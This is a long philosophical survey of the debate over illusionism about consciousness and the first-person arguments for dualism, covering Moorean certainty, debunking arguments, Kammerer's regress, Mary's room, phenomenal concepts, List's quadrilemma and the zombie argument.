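If Anna is 99.9 per cent sure that she is in pain, she cannot consistently be more than 0.1 per cent sure of the illusionist's premises taken together, even if she cannot say which of them is wrong. By the same reasoning, someone who is 60 per cent sure of the premises cannot be more than 40 per cent sure that anyone is in pain. A person who starts out confident of both must become less confident of at least one, but consistency alone does not determine which has the better support.

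Illusionists may object that the first premise assumes what the realist set out to prove. Daniel Stoljar, who uses "I perceive a red object" where Chalmers uses pain, denies this. According to Loginov, Stoljar thinks we can know that we see red or feel pain without first taking a position on illusionism, just as Moore could know by perception that he had hands without first taking a position on scepticism. Chalmers defends his own argument in the same way but thinks Moore's proof does beg the question, because it cannot deal with the possibility that we live in a simulation. Loginov answers that the proof leaves open what external things are made of, so it would still work if Moore's hands were simulated. Philosophers still disagree about how good Moore's reply to the sceptic was. Wright (2025), in *So, Was Moore Basically Right?*, disputes Adam Leite's claim that our ordinary beliefs are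 enough to neutralise scepticism without any theory of knowledge.

Chalmers imagines the quarrel between realist and illusionist continuing. The illusionist says that people would find it obvious that they feel pain even if they did not. The realist agrees, but replies that the evidence is that people feel pain, not that they find this obvious. Chalmers admits that from the outside the illusionist has the more interesting side, while the realist seems to be stamping a foot. But when he reflects on all the data as a conscious being, he still thinks the realist is right.

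The realist is right to make that concession. If people would call experience obvious whether or not it existed, their saying so has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that it exists, even if a billion people say it. The evidence has to be the pain itself, which the neurologist doesn't feel. This does not defeat the argument, because a single pain is enough to make strong illusionism false, but each of us has to supply the premise from our own case.

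### Illusionism as the default

Dennett put the burden of proof on illusionism's rivals. He held that illusionism is the default theory of consciousness, and that we should thoroughly explore the ordinary possibility of an illusion before turning to exotic theories, especially ones that make few predictions. Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, agrees entirely and says he had made the case more mildly only for tactical reasons.

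Frankish's case rests on how strange phenomenal properties would be. If a property resists physical explanation, or if we can detect it only from one point of view, he thinks the simplest explanation is that it is illusory. Ball lightning and dark matter are strange too, but as Loginov explains the argument, such things are either publicly observable or part of a theory about what is publicly observable, while phenomenal consciousness is supposedly neither. Frankish also describes how a thing could seem to have a property that nothing has. Richard Gregory built a wooden object that, only from one exact angle, looks like a solid Penrose triangle, an impossible figure whose three bars appear to join at right angles. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggests that certain brain states are like Gregory's object in that they seem to have a feel only when we introspect.

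The obvious objection to illusionism is that it denies the thing a theory of consciousness has to explain. Frankish replies that this begs the question, because both sides want to explain what we call "conscious experience" and disagree about whether it involves real phenomenal properties or an illusion of them. He recommends that we stop trusting the intuition that such properties are real and try illusionism as a research programme to see whether it is productive. He admits that illusionists can so far offer only vague sketches of how the illusion arises.

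This is reasonable advice about what to investigate first. Everyone needs an account of why people talk about their experiences as they do, and a realist loses nothing by looking for one. But it does not follow that we should believe illusionism until somebody refutes it. A detective may start with the lead that is easiest to check without thinking it the most likely. Frankish needs the further claim that a hidden mechanism is more probable than a real phenomenal property. Whether Anna should accept that claim depends partly on how good her evidence from her own pain is, and Gregory's audience had no evidence of that kind about the triangle.

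### Explaining why we say we are conscious

Whoever is right, something must explain why people say things like "I can't see how this feeling could be physical". Chalmers calls the task of explaining this the meta-problem of consciousness, which is roughly the problem of why we think there is a problem of consciousness. Talking is behaviour, and he assumes that neural or computational mechanisms can explain behaviour, so he counts this among the "easy" problems, for which we at least know what sort of explanation to look for. If we also assume that experiences have no phenomenal properties, the meta-problem becomes Frankish's illusion problem, which is to explain why experiences seem to have them. Chalmers does not make that assumption, though he has said that he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist.

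Suppose neuroscientists succeed, and can trace every step from Anna's burn to her saying that no neuron could feel like this. An illusionist can then give what Chalmers calls a debunking argument:

1. Some correct explanation of why we believe what we do about consciousness is independent of consciousness itself.
2. If an independent explanation of this kind exists, we are not justified in holding the beliefs.
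3. So we are not justified in what we believe about consciousness.

The debunking argument is meant to take away our reason for believing in experience, not to prove that there is none. Similarly, a man who believes his attic is haunted because of noises at night should lose confidence when a plumber shows him the loose pipe causing them, even though the pipe doesn't rule out a ghost.

Chalmers replies that the word "independent" changes meaning between the premises. A physicist could explain in terms of particles why you believe there is a table in front of you, without mentioning a table. Your belief would still be justified, because the table is made of some of those particles and helped cause the belief. In the same way, an explanation of Anna's belief that mentions only neurons may still involve her pain, if her pain is part of what the neurons are doing or part of the belief. The argument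 works only if experience plays no part in causing or making up the belief, and solving the meta-problem would not establish that. Even if experience played no part, Chalmers thinks acquaintance might justify the belief. *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* also uses acquaintance to answer the objection that a belief about an experience is justified only if the experience helped cause it.

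The reply about tables is easiest for a physicalist who identifies pain with a brain state, since the brain state is among the causes of what Anna says. David Papineau, commenting on Chalmers's article, argues that orthodox physicalism of this kind offers a natural solution to the challenges posed by consciousness. The argument is much more awkward for a dualist who thinks that experience has no physical effects. Chalmers makes the awkwardness explicit in a second argument:

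1. There is an explanation of our intuitions about experience that is independent of experience.
2. If so, and if the intuitions are correct, their being correct is a coincidence.
3. Their being correct is not a coincidence.
4. Therefore they are not correct.

This conclusion is much stronger than the debunker's, and acquaintance doesn't help against it, because a justified belief can still be true by coincidence. A dualist can say that laws of nature link brain states to experiences and so make our intuitions true. But Chalmers grants that we then seem very lucky in our laws, since the same brains might have produced the same claims in a world without experience. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the match between our intuitions and the truth "a separate and additional miracle". Chalmers thinks the best way out, for dualists and physicalists alike, is to hold that experience carries out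 the processes that lead us to talk about it. That would remove most of the coincidence, but a dualist could then no longer hold that experience accompanies brain activity without affecting it.

### Where the feeling of certainty comes from

The first premise of these arguments relies on an explanation that nobody has yet fully worked out. The most developed accounts try to explain why we feel we cannot be wrong about our experiences.

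Shabasson (2021), in *Illusionism about Phenomenal Consciousness*, bases his explanation of the illusion on three hypotheses. The first is that we cannot introspect how the brain sorts its own states. When you look at a tomato, some process classifies your sensory state as the kind that red things cause, and you can report the result but not how the process reached it. The second is that we feel infallible about these reports. You can look again if you doubt that the tomato is red, but you can do nothing comparable if you doubt that it *seems* red to you. Shabasson suggests that we feel infallible about judgments that we have neither the means nor the inclination to check. The third is that whoever judges something believes that she has some justification for it. So when Anna judges that she is in a certain kind of pain, she feels that she cannot be wrong and believes that she has good grounds,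 but she cannot detect how she reached the judgment. According to Shabasson, she then unconsciously and wrongly infers that her state has a special quality with which she is directly acquainted.

One could object that we cannot check whether we are brains in vats either, and yet we do not feel infallible about that. Shabasson answers that a brain in a vat would be under a perceptual illusion, and that we are in the habit of checking our perceptions. He presents his account of the feeling of infallibility as speculation, and says that the rest of his theory requires only that we have this feeling.

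People who learn that two lines are the same length easily believe it, even while one still looks longer. In *Can you believe it?*, the French philosopher François Kammerer asks why it is so much harder to believe that experience is an illusion. As Frankish summarises his answer, introspection relies on an inborn theory of how we come to know things. According to this theory, we perceive the world through experiences, and when we are deceived we have a misleading one. Being deceived about having an experience would then already involve having one, so the claim that experience is an illusion seems absurd to us whether or not it is true. Closer To Truth's *Kammerer's Introspective Illusionism* describes the resulting view that we grasp our phenomenal states through concepts that represent them as states we know in a special way.

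Wolfgang Schwarz's January 2023 blog post *Kammerer on acquaintance and certainty* defends a rival explanation on which the certainty is real. Schwarz proposes a design for a mind that makes good use of its senses. Each stimulation of the sense organs makes the mind certain of a special "imaginary" proposition, from which it works out what the world is probably like. What we think of as facts about how things feel may be propositions of this kind. This would explain why, sitting at a desk, you can completely rule out that you are now on an ordinary skiing trip with the wind in your face, though you might not rule out that you are dreaming of a desk.

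Kammerer objected to this kind of explanation in *Certainty and our sense of acquaintance with experiences*, doubting that we are really certain. People can mistake sudden cold for pain, they think their visual field is more detailed than it is, and illusionists believe that they have no phenomenal experiences at all. Schwarz replies that mistaking cold for pain is a mistake about how to classify the experience, like thinking that gnocchi are pasta while knowing exactly what they are made of. Illusionists, he says, deny that we have states that fit a certain conception, which is compatible with being certain of *something* whenever one's senses are at work. In the comments Kammerer answers that we have no conception of experience free of our inborn theory, so if we are certain of anything about consciousness, it must be something we understand through that theory. He also points out that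 certainty, for instance about a truth of arithmetic, doesn't usually bring a sense of direct contact with its object. Schwarz accepts that certainty alone doesn't explain that sense and suggests that the direct way in which perception produces the certainty might.

If Schwarz is right, the realist does have the certainty that the Moorean argument relies on, but only about something close to the wordless "it is like *this*" that the coffee tasters example did not call into doubt, and an illusionist may have no reason to deny that. If Shabasson or Kammerer is right, we would feel just as certain whether or not we had phenomenal experiences, so the feeling is no evidence that we do. Explaining the feeling this way would not be evidence against them either, since facts about the brain presumably also explain why we feel certain that two and two are four.

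### Kammerer's regress

Kammerer (2022), in *How can you be so sure?*, argues that the Moorean argument cannot get the support it needs without begging the question. He thinks Moore's method works only against opponents like the sceptic about the external world, who points to a possibility we cannot rule out without giving any positive reason to think it actual. Einstein, by contrast, gave reasons for denying absolute simultaneity, and nobody can refute him by insisting that two events obviously happened at the same time. Nor can we refute astronomers by pointing out that the Sun looks the size of the Moon. Kammerer puts illusionism with these scientific claims because he thinks the arguments from strangeness and from coincidence give positive reasons to believe it.

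The realist therefore needs a stronger kind of certainty, which Kammerer calls super-Moorean and explains in comments on a blog post by Schwitzgebel. We have super-Moorean certainty of a claim if we can conclusively rule out its denial without first accepting any contentious philosophical thesis, even when strong scientific and metaphysical arguments support the denial. To have this certainty about her pain, Anna would need a very unusual relation to it. Kammerer thinks such a relation is as hard to fit into nature as phenomenal pain, and as unnecessary for explaining what she says. The illusionist can debunk the belief that she has this relation.

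The realist may answer that it is super-Moorean certain that we have super-Moorean certainty about pain. This requires another special relation, to the first one, and the illusionist debunks that too. The exchange can't go on forever, because it depends on common sense. People have strong intuitions about whether they are in pain, and perhaps about whether they could be wrong about it, but nobody has a pre-theoretical intuition about the tenth level of certainty. At some level the realist has to bring in a philosophical theory, such as the theory of acquaintance. Kammerer thinks that any theory strong enough for the purpose will already imply that illusionism is false, so he says the realist begs the question at that point.

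Schwitzgebel (2022), in *How to Defeat Higher-Order Regress Arguments for Skepticism*, compares this to an argument of David Hume's. Hume reasoned that we should have a little doubt about 7 + 5 = 12, a further doubt about how much doubt is appropriate, and so on until no confidence remains. Schwitzgebel thinks that both arguments fail. The realist could refuse to climb beyond the first few levels. Or the doubts could shrink as they go up. Suppose the first takes 5 percentage points off a confidence of 100 per cent, and each later one takes half as much as the one before. The total loss is

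5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10,

so confidence never falls below 90 per cent, which may be enough. Higher levels of reflection might also restore confidence, if one decides that one's earlier doubts were excessive.

Kammerer answers in the comments that Hume raised merely possible doubts, while his own argument gives a positive reason against the realist at every level. He also denies that he relies on an infinite regress, since the realist runs out of intuitions at some finite level. Much then depends on how strong the reasons are at the higher levels. If each level lowered the realist's confidence by 5 points, none would be left after twenty levels. But Kammerer concedes that he should ideally argue at length for his claim about the higher levels, and Schwitzgebel sees no reason to infer from a good argument against the first level that there are equally good arguments against the rest.

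Loginov questions the first step of the regress, doubting that illusionism can challenge common sense as relativity did. Physicists confirmed specific predictions of Einstein's theory and built research programmes on it, and illusionism has no comparable support. Kammerer could reply that scientists sometimes choose the simpler of two theories that make the same predictions. Loginov accepts this in principle but finds it less clear that simplicity favours illusionism. If the scientific case is weaker than Kammerer supposes, ordinary Moorean certainty may be enough to reject illusionism after all.

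Even if the regress works, it doesn't show that realists have no good reason for what they believe, though it may well stop them from winning the debate by appealing to obviousness. The ban on contentious philosophical theses only limits what a realist may use to persuade an illusionist. If Anna is acquainted with her pain, that acquaintance supports her belief that she is in pain, even if she has never heard of the theory and could not defend it to Kammerer. His own summary, quoted by Closer To Truth, is that the Moorean argument "fails (or is dialectically irrelevant)", and the regress supports the claim in brackets better than the claim that the argument fails.

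### Whether illusionism contradicts itself

Katalin Balog, a realist who thinks that physicalism can account for experience, tries to refute strong illusionism in *The Abolition of Phenomena* (2023) without appealing to how obvious experience is. The argument starts from the concepts we use in introspection. Like Chalmers, Balog holds that when someone attends to their pain and thinks "this feeling", the pain is part of the thought, so the thought could not occur without it. An illusionist speaking in the first person would have to say "I am aware of q but q doesn't exist", where q is an experience. Balog says that weakening this to "what appears to be q" does not help, because appearance and reality are the same for an experience.

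An illusionist can instead state the view in the third person, as the claim that a brain represents itself as having a property it lacks. That doesn't look contradictory. Balog replies that a claim is false if any one of its formulations is contradictory. "Water is not H2O" doesn't look contradictory either, but it is false because it expresses the same proposition as "water is not water". This reply works only if the first-person and third-person formulations express the same proposition, and an illusionist has no reason to grant that thoughts about pain contain pains. Even Chalmers thinks that strong illusionism is coherent. The illusion could be a false judgment that involves no experience, just as someone may judge that their vision is sharp out to the edges without having a sharp experience there.

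Balog makes a more damaging point about how we could think of phenomenal properties if nothing has them. We can form the idea of a unicorn from the ideas of a horse and a horn, and we can explain belief in ghosts by describing the appearances that misled people. Neither method seems to work for the painfulness of pain, because we don't build the idea of it from simpler ones and painfulness is itself an appearance. If our introspective concepts refer to no property at all, they should seem meaningless to us, and they don't. If they refer to properties that nothing has, illusionists must explain how we came to refer to so many of them so precisely. Frankish suggests that a concept's role in our thinking might fix what it refers to, which Balog calls "little more than hand-waving". That seems fair at present, but the theory is new, and lacking this explanation doesn't make it contradictory.

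### When only one party finds it obvious

Online arguments about consciousness often stall because the two sides disagree about what the evidence is. One person says that experience obviously exists and needs explaining. The other has no idea what this means beyond the brain representing its surroundings and its own states and being able to report on them. The first takes the evidence to be "I am in pain", while the second takes it to be "I judge, and am inclined to say, that I am in pain". Chalmers's imaginary realist and illusionist have the same disagreement, except that his illusionist admits to finding experience obvious.

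It is hard to know what the first person should conclude from the second person's bafflement. The second person might lack something that the first has, but it is more likely that both have the same kind of experience. Perhaps only one of them feels that it needs a special explanation, or the word "qualia" suggests to one of them something ghostly that the other never meant by it. In either of these last two cases, the bafflement is no evidence that the first person's pain is unreal, but it does count against the idea that everyone who has an experience will recognise it from a philosopher's description.

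This matters for the Moorean argument because the existence of Moore's hands is part of common sense, and it isn't clear that the existence of phenomenal consciousness is. Loginov allows that people in pain cannot help believing that they are in pain, just as people shown two hands cannot help believing that there are two hands. But he denies that the existence of phenomenal consciousness belongs to common sense, and concludes that Chalmers's argument cannot refute illusionism. If he is right, the realist needs an argument other than an appeal to common sense to get from "I am in pain" to the denial of illusionism.

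Chalmers assumes, as a first approximation, that the intuitions behind the hard problem are strong and widely shared, and says he would welcome experiments that test this. When he wrote, psychologists had mostly studied related questions. Gottlieb and Lombrozo, for example, asked people how hard various phenomena are for science to explain, and found they judged phenomena tied to subjective experience relatively hard. This gives his assumption some support, though people can think something is hard to explain without thinking it is non-physical.

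The experimental philosophers Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery (2010) asked ordinary people about a robot and found them much more willing to say that it could see red than that it could feel pain. Philosophers treat both as standard examples of phenomenal consciousness, so a robot without experience should lack both. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people do not have a single category of phenomenal consciousness that covers the two. Chalmers replies that he predicted the result in 1996. He argues that everyday words for mental states have both a functional and a phenomenal meaning, and that "pain" suggests the phenomenal one more strongly than "see" does. On his reading, people who say that the robot sees red mean that it can detect red things.

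The study can't distinguish between these interpretations, since people with no unified concept and people who hear "see" functionally would give the same answers. Either interpretation causes trouble for Stoljar's version of the Moorean argument. If in ordinary speech a robot can see red without any experience, then "I perceive a red object" may be as obvious as Moore's hands and still be acceptable to an illusionist. Chalmers's choice of pain avoids this difficulty, because people are reluctant to say that a robot feels pain. Their reluctance shows that they think pain requires something a robot lacks, but not that this missing thing is phenomenal. They might think that pain requires a living body.

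## Arguments from the first-person point of view to dualism

Even if illusionism is false and Anna really feels pain, dualists still have to show that her pain is not physical. Several of their best-known arguments start from the fact that an experience always has a subject. The burn feels a certain way to Anna, and a neurologist who had never felt pain could study every detail of her brain without finding out how it feels to her. Physical facts, by contrast, seem to be open to anyone who investigates them. The arguments differ in how they get from this contrast to the conclusion that experience is more than physical.

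### Nagel's bat

Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, chose bats because hardly anyone doubts that they have experiences and because they perceive the world in a way that we do not. Most bats find objects by shrieking and detecting the echoes. We can try to imagine having webbed arms, catching insects in our mouths and spending the day upside down in an attic, but at most we will learn what it would be like for us to behave like bats. Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat. Since we build everything we imagine out of our own experiences, we can form only a rough idea of this, for instance that bats feel some kind of pain, fear and hunger.

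For Nagel, a point of view is a type that many individuals can share, so a neurologist who has burned his own hand can understand what someone else with a burned hand feels. But he has to be enough like that person to take up their point of view, and understanding physics does not require this similarity. A Martian scientist who could not see could still understand lightning. We learn what lightning is by setting aside how it looks to us and studying electrical discharges, which creatures with other senses can study too. If we set aside how a pain feels to the sufferer, however, we seem to get further from what we wanted to understand.

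Nagel concludes that we do not yet understand how physicalism could be true, and he says it would be a mistake to conclude that it is false. Similarly, an early Greek philosopher who was told that matter is energy would have heard a truth without having any idea of what made it true. Nagel thinks we may even have evidence for a claim that we understand this badly. If someone who knows nothing about metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later, he has good reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, though he cannot say how. Nagel thinks physicalists still have to explain what it would be for a brain process to be a feeling, but he does not treat their failure so far as a refutation.

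### Mary's black-and-white room

Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, drew the conclusion that Nagel avoided. He imagined a scientist called Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and television. She knows every physical fact about people and their surroundings, including everything in a finished physics, chemistry and neurophysiology. Then she comes out and sees something red. Jackson argued:

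1. Before her release, Mary knows all the physical facts about other people.
2. Before her release, Mary does not know everything about other people, because she learns something about them when she comes out.
3. So there are truths about other people that are not part of the physicalist's story.

Jackson's knowledge argument concerns what Mary knows about other people's experiences, because everyone agrees that Mary herself changes when she first sees red. Her brain enters a new state, and a physicalist can accept that she learns about that state. But she also seems to learn what other people have been experiencing all along, although she already knew every physical fact about them. Jackson added that her earlier ignorance did not come from a weak imagination or a failure to think things through. It is hard to believe that she could have worked out what seeing red is like in her room with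 a little more logic.

Paul Churchland objected that the knowledge argument would also refute dualism. If a dualist had lectured Mary about non-physical qualities over the black-and-white television, she would still have learned something on leaving the room. Jackson answered that such lectures would cover only part of what there is to know about those qualities, whereas all of physics can be taught in black and white. His answer protects dualism from the objection, but it also suggests that Mary's problem lies in what people can learn from lectures. It takes a further argument to show that what she missed was non-physical. Jackson called his premises highly plausible but not demonstrable. He changed his mind in the late 1990s and now defends physicalism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*.

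### Brute necessities

Gertler separates two claims that are easy to run together. One is about knowledge, and says that nobody can fully understand experience by objective methods, meaning methods that different researchers could use on the same thing with the same results. Introspection is not objective in this sense, because only Anna can introspect Anna's pain. The other is dualism itself, which is about what experience is. Mary's case supports the claim about knowledge. To get from there to dualism, we need another premise:

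1. Nobody could work out what it is like to see red from the physical facts alone.
2. If the physical facts necessitated what it is like, someone who knew them all could in principle work it out.
3. So the physical facts do not necessitate what it is like.

The second premise is that there are no brute necessities. Type-B physicalists reject this premise. If brains and experiences have a necessary connection that nobody can work out, the physical facts about Mary's friends determine what they feel when they look at a tomato, even though Mary cannot work out that feeling from those facts. A dualist who does not rule this out can conclude only what Nagel did, that we do not understand how physicalism could be true.

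Dualists have a reason for ruling out a brute necessity that links physical facts to experience. Gertler points out that a Mary who had never seen an ice cube could still deduce how one behaves from the facts about its molecules. Dualists hold that scientists never need brute necessities to explain anything except experience, and that it would be odd for nature to contain them in just one place. Physicalists can answer that experience is a special case because it is the only thing we know by having it as well as by studying it.

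In *The first-personal argument against physicalism*, List (2023) mentions two ways some facts could determine others that nobody could derive from them. The connection might be too complex for humans to compute, or we might be able to learn it only by investigation, as we learned that water is H2O. Neither seems to help physicalists much with Mary, because Jackson allows her unlimited logical skill, and the comparison with water faces Chalmers's objection to type-B physicalists.

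Tim Crane and Robert Howell take a bolder position, which they call subjective physicalism. They hold that some physical facts are not "book-learning" facts, because a person can learn them only by having a certain experience. They can then accept everything Jackson says about what Mary learns and still deny that it is non-physical. But List thinks this already goes beyond physicalism as people usually understand it, and it doesn't explain why experience should be the one thing that nobody can learn about from books.

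### Whether Mary learns a new fact

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that Mary gains an ability rather than information. She can now imagine and remember red, just as someone who has read everything about bicycles gains an ability by learning to ride one. If that is all she gains, physicalists have no missing fact to account for.

Jackson replied by adding to the story. While in the room, Mary heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds. When she sees the tomato, she thinks that she now knows what other people experience, but then she remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising wildly from a single case. She seems to be asking whether something is true of other people. She is not wondering about her abilities, which stay the same throughout, so anyone who thinks she gained only abilities has to say what she is asking about.

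When Mary first sees red, she may only be thinking in a new way about a fact she already knew. Similarly, someone who knows that Samuel Clemens came from Missouri may be surprised to read that Mark Twain did, though they were the same man. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, explains why ordinary examples like this may not be enough to answer the dualist. People usually associate two names for one man with different facts about him, such as that he wrote famous novels and that he was somebody's neighbour. If Mary also associated her new concept with a further property of the experience, a dualist could ask whether that property was physical.

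Many physicalists therefore say that our concepts of our own experiences, or phenomenal concepts, work in a special way, and that this would make Mary's surprise predictable even if everything about her were physical. This is the phenomenal concept strategy. Its supporters disagree about what makes these concepts special:

- Brian Loar compares them to the concept of a kind of cactus that you can recognise as "one of those" without knowing any botany. With an experience, he adds, we do not need some further property to recognise it by, because we pick it out by the experience itself.
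- Christopher Hill thinks that we use separate mental faculties for phenomenal and physical concepts, an idea that he developed from Nagel's article. Nagel had suggested that we imagine a brain process by imagining that we perceive it, but imagine a pain by putting ourselves into a state like pain. Since we can do either without the other, it will seem that the pain could occur without the brain process even if they are the same thing.
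- David Papineau holds that a phenomenal concept contains the experience it refers to, much as quotation marks contain a word. In her room Mary had no experience of red to put inside.

If any of these accounts is right, a wholly physical Mary would be just as surprised as a Mary with non-physical experiences, so her surprise would have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and would not favour dualism. *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, a paper defending this approach, argues that however much we know about someone's brain, we can always think that a certain feeling might be absent, and that this is compatible with physicalism.

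Chalmers's master argument is an objection to every version of the phenomenal concept strategy. Physicalists who use the strategy need a special feature of phenomenal concepts, C, that explains what happens to Mary and can itself be explained in physical terms. Chalmers argues that if we can conceive of zombies that lack C, the physical facts do not explain C, and a new explanatory gap replaces the old one. If we cannot, zombies have C too. But Chalmers thinks that a zombie Mary who left her room would gain only some abilities and the thought "I am in this state now". She would learn nothing substantial about seeing red, since there is nothing it is like for her. In that case C does not explain what the real Mary learns.

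Balog suggested that a zombie's word for consciousness would refer to one of its brain states, so a zombie who claimed to be conscious would be telling the truth. Chalmers finds this implausible. He thinks that if one zombie claimed to be conscious in some more than functional sense and another denied it, the second would be right. Malatesti argues in *Thinking about Phenomenal Concepts* that the master argument does not advance the debate.

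How well the strategy works depends largely on how much the physicalist has to explain. C may well explain why a physical creature could not get from its physical concepts to its phenomenal ones, and a zombie would be stuck in the same way. But C would not explain why Mary's new thought is knowledge of a real quality, since zombies could have C without any such quality. So the strategy weakens the inference from Mary's ignorance to dualism, but gives no positive reason to think that the quality she discovers is physical.

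### Hard to believe or hard to explain

In *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, Papineau (2010) argues that physicalists were wrong to accept that their theory leaves something unexplained, because identities need no explanation. You can ask why Mark Twain had two names, but not why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens. If pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres, nobody has to explain why the firing comes with pain. In his view, we keep asking because we do not believe that they are the same thing. Even people who call themselves physicalists say that the brain "generates" experience or "gives rise to" it, which implies that the two are different things, like fire and smoke.

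Papineau thinks we find it hard to believe that experiences are brain states because of how we think about experiences. When we think about seeing red, we often see or imagine something red. When we think about activity in V4, a brain area involved in vision, we usually don't. We then feel that the description of the brain has left the experience out. He calls this the antipathetic fallacy. It is a fallacy because we can refer to an experience without having or imagining it.

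Pär Sundström objected that we should then feel the same resistance to "the experience of seeing red is John's most salient current experience", but we do not seem to. Papineau answers that perhaps we quietly imagine red when we think of John's experience, and he would like to see experiments on this. Robinson, in *Papineau's Conceptual Dualism and the Distinctness Intuition*, offers a rival explanation that is compatible with dualism and involves no fallacy. Whether our resistance is a mistake is therefore still open.

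Papineau also argues that the resistance is no evidence for dualism, since people would feel it just as much if dualism were false. Like the argument from coincidence, this works only against dualists who think experience has no physical effects.

Papineau is right that a true identity leaves nothing to explain, but we still need a reason to think the identity is true. As McLaughlin granted, correlations between brain states and experiences are not enough. *Identités psychophysiques et inférence à la meilleure explication* argues that the identities cannot be justified as the best explanation of these correlations, because they would then be brute facts, like the dualist's laws. The physicalist has to start instead from the premise that experiences cause things. Papineau has such an argument, based on the principle that physical events have sufficient physical causes, and his reply to the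 explanatory gap is only as strong as that argument.

### List's first-personal argument

A dualist might want an argument that does not depend on what Mary or anyone else could deduce. List offers one:

1. Some facts about experience are first-personal, such as the fact that I am in pain.
2. Physical facts are third-personal, meaning that they are the same from every point of view.
3. First-personal facts do not supervene on third-personal facts.
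4. So some facts about experience do not supervene on physical facts, and physicalism is false.

One set of facts supervenes on another if the first could not differ without some difference in the second. Lewis's example was a picture printed in dots, where you cannot turn a triangle into a circle without changing the dots. Brute necessities do not affect the argument, because it concerns which facts fix which, not what anyone could work out.

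To defend the third premise, List borrows Lewis's story about two gods who live on different mountains. Each god knows every third-personal fact about the world, but neither knows which of the two he is. List also states the point formally, with *w* as the complete collection of third-personal facts and *p* as a point of view within it. The truth of "Anna is in pain" depends only on *w*, while the truth of "I am in pain" depends on the pair ⟨*w*, *p*⟩. "I am in pain" is true at ⟨*w*, Anna⟩ and false at ⟨*w*, neurologist⟩, even though *w* is the same in both, so *w* does not settle whether I am in pain.

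Few people would dispute that physical facts are third-personal, though List mentions some interpretations of quantum mechanics on which facts depend on an observer. Critics usually deny instead that there are first-personal facts. When Anna says "I am in pain" and the neurologist says "Anna is in pain", they may be reporting the same fact, just as someone in Munich who says "it is raining here" reports the same fact as someone who says "it is raining in Munich". Similarly, a map of the world can show every place without an arrow marked "you are here". List replies, following Chalmers, that we have to explain "the world as I find it", in which I am one particular person.

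Some physicalists, including John Perry, have also used the comparison with "here" and "now" against Jackson. They suggest that Mary's discovery is like finding out what time it is, which you might not know even if you knew every objective fact. The comparison fits Mary badly, because she could know exactly who and where she was and what time it was, and still not know what her friends experience when they see a tomato.

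The comparison is much more effective against List. His reasoning about the two gods has nothing to do with what experiences are like, and it applies equally to the fact that it is now 2024, which List gives as an example of a fact that depends on one's position but is not first-personal. Besides, the third-personal facts in *w* already include that Anna is in pain. Even if *w* leaves open which person I am, the physical facts in *w* might still fix that Anna is in pain and how it feels to her. Dualists and physicalists disagree about whether they do, and List's argument does not settle the matter.

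List accepts that his argument counts against standard dualism too. Adding non-physical properties to the world lengthens the list of third-personal facts, but the list still leaves out which subject I am. Nagel made a similar point against dualism in 1965.

### The quadrilemma

In a second paper, List (2023), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, asks what else we would have to accept if there were first-personal facts. He argues that four plausible claims cannot all be true:

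- First-person realism: for every conscious subject, there are first-personal facts.
- Non-solipsism: there is more than one conscious subject.
- Non-fragmentation: all the facts that hold in a world can hold together.
- One world: reality is a single world.

Suppose Anna's whole experience at this moment is X and the neurologist's is Y. If first-person realism is true, reality includes both the facts "I am in X" and "I am in Y". But nobody could have both complete experiences at once, so there is no point of view from which both facts hold. Therefore, either one world contains facts that cannot hold together, or the two facts belong to different worlds.

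An objector might say that the only facts are that "I am in X" is true from Anna's point of view and "I am in Y" is true from the neurologist's, and that these are compatible. List replies that both facts are third-personal because they hold from every point of view, so someone who accepts only these has given up first-person realism. Any three of the four claims are consistent, but giving up the remaining one always has a drawback.

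Caspar Hare gives up non-solipsism in his theory of egocentric presentism. On this view, other people function as sentient beings do, but only his own experiences are present. If someone else burns a hand, their pain is not present. Hare accepts the strange consequence that for millions of years before he was born, creatures lived and died without any present experiences.

Kit Fine has described, without endorsing it, a view that gives up non-fragmentation, and Martin Lipman leans towards such a view. Everyone's first-personal facts then belong to one world, but they are divided into fragments. Facts within a fragment are consistent with one another, but facts from different fragments need not be. We would therefore have to abandon the usual idea in logic and metaphysics that the facts making up a possible world are consistent with one another.

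List tentatively prefers to give up the claim that there is only one world. In his view, each conscious subject has their own world, made up of the shared third-personal facts and the subject's own first-personal ones. All these worlds are real, but only one is present to each subject. Anna and the neurologist would share the third-personal facts, including that they are in the same room, but they would be in different worlds. List admits that this is counterintuitive.

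The remaining option is to reject first-person realism and hold that Anna's thought "I am in pain" states no fact beyond the fact that Anna is in pain. The drawback is that there is then no special fact about which person is me. The philosopher Benj Hellie asks why, of all subjects, this one's pains are the ones he feels, and on this view no fact could answer his question. List thinks that most physicalists and dualists are already committed to this view, whether they say so or not. He suspects that Chalmers, who speaks of first-person "data" rather than first-person facts, would readily admit it.

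Giving up first-person realism seems to be the least demanding of the four choices. We already accept that no objective description of the world specifies which day is today, and we do not conclude that the description has left out a day. We also do not have to deny that Anna's pain is real or that it feels the way it does. But a dualist who makes this choice cannot use List's argument against physicalists, and has to return to the Mary argument and defend the premise that there are no brute necessities.

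## Who must show that zombies are impossible

Mary's case is about what someone could work out from the physical facts, whereas the zombie argument starts from what someone could coherently describe. Imagine a twin of Anna who matches her particle for particle, in a world physically identical to ours. The twin's hand blisters, she cries out, and the neurologist sees the usual activity on the screen, but she feels nothing. Hardly anyone thinks that such zombies exist, and Chalmers expects that any real copy of him would be conscious. The dualist claims only that the twin could have existed. If she could, the physical facts do not necessitate Anna's pain, and physicalism is false. Much of the dispute is over whether dualists must show that zombies are possible or physicalists must show that they are not.

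### The argument and its kinds of conceivability

Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, writes P for all the microphysical truths about the universe and Q for some truth about experience, such as that Anna is in pain. The simplest version of his argument is:

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
3. If it is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false.
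4. So physicalism is false.

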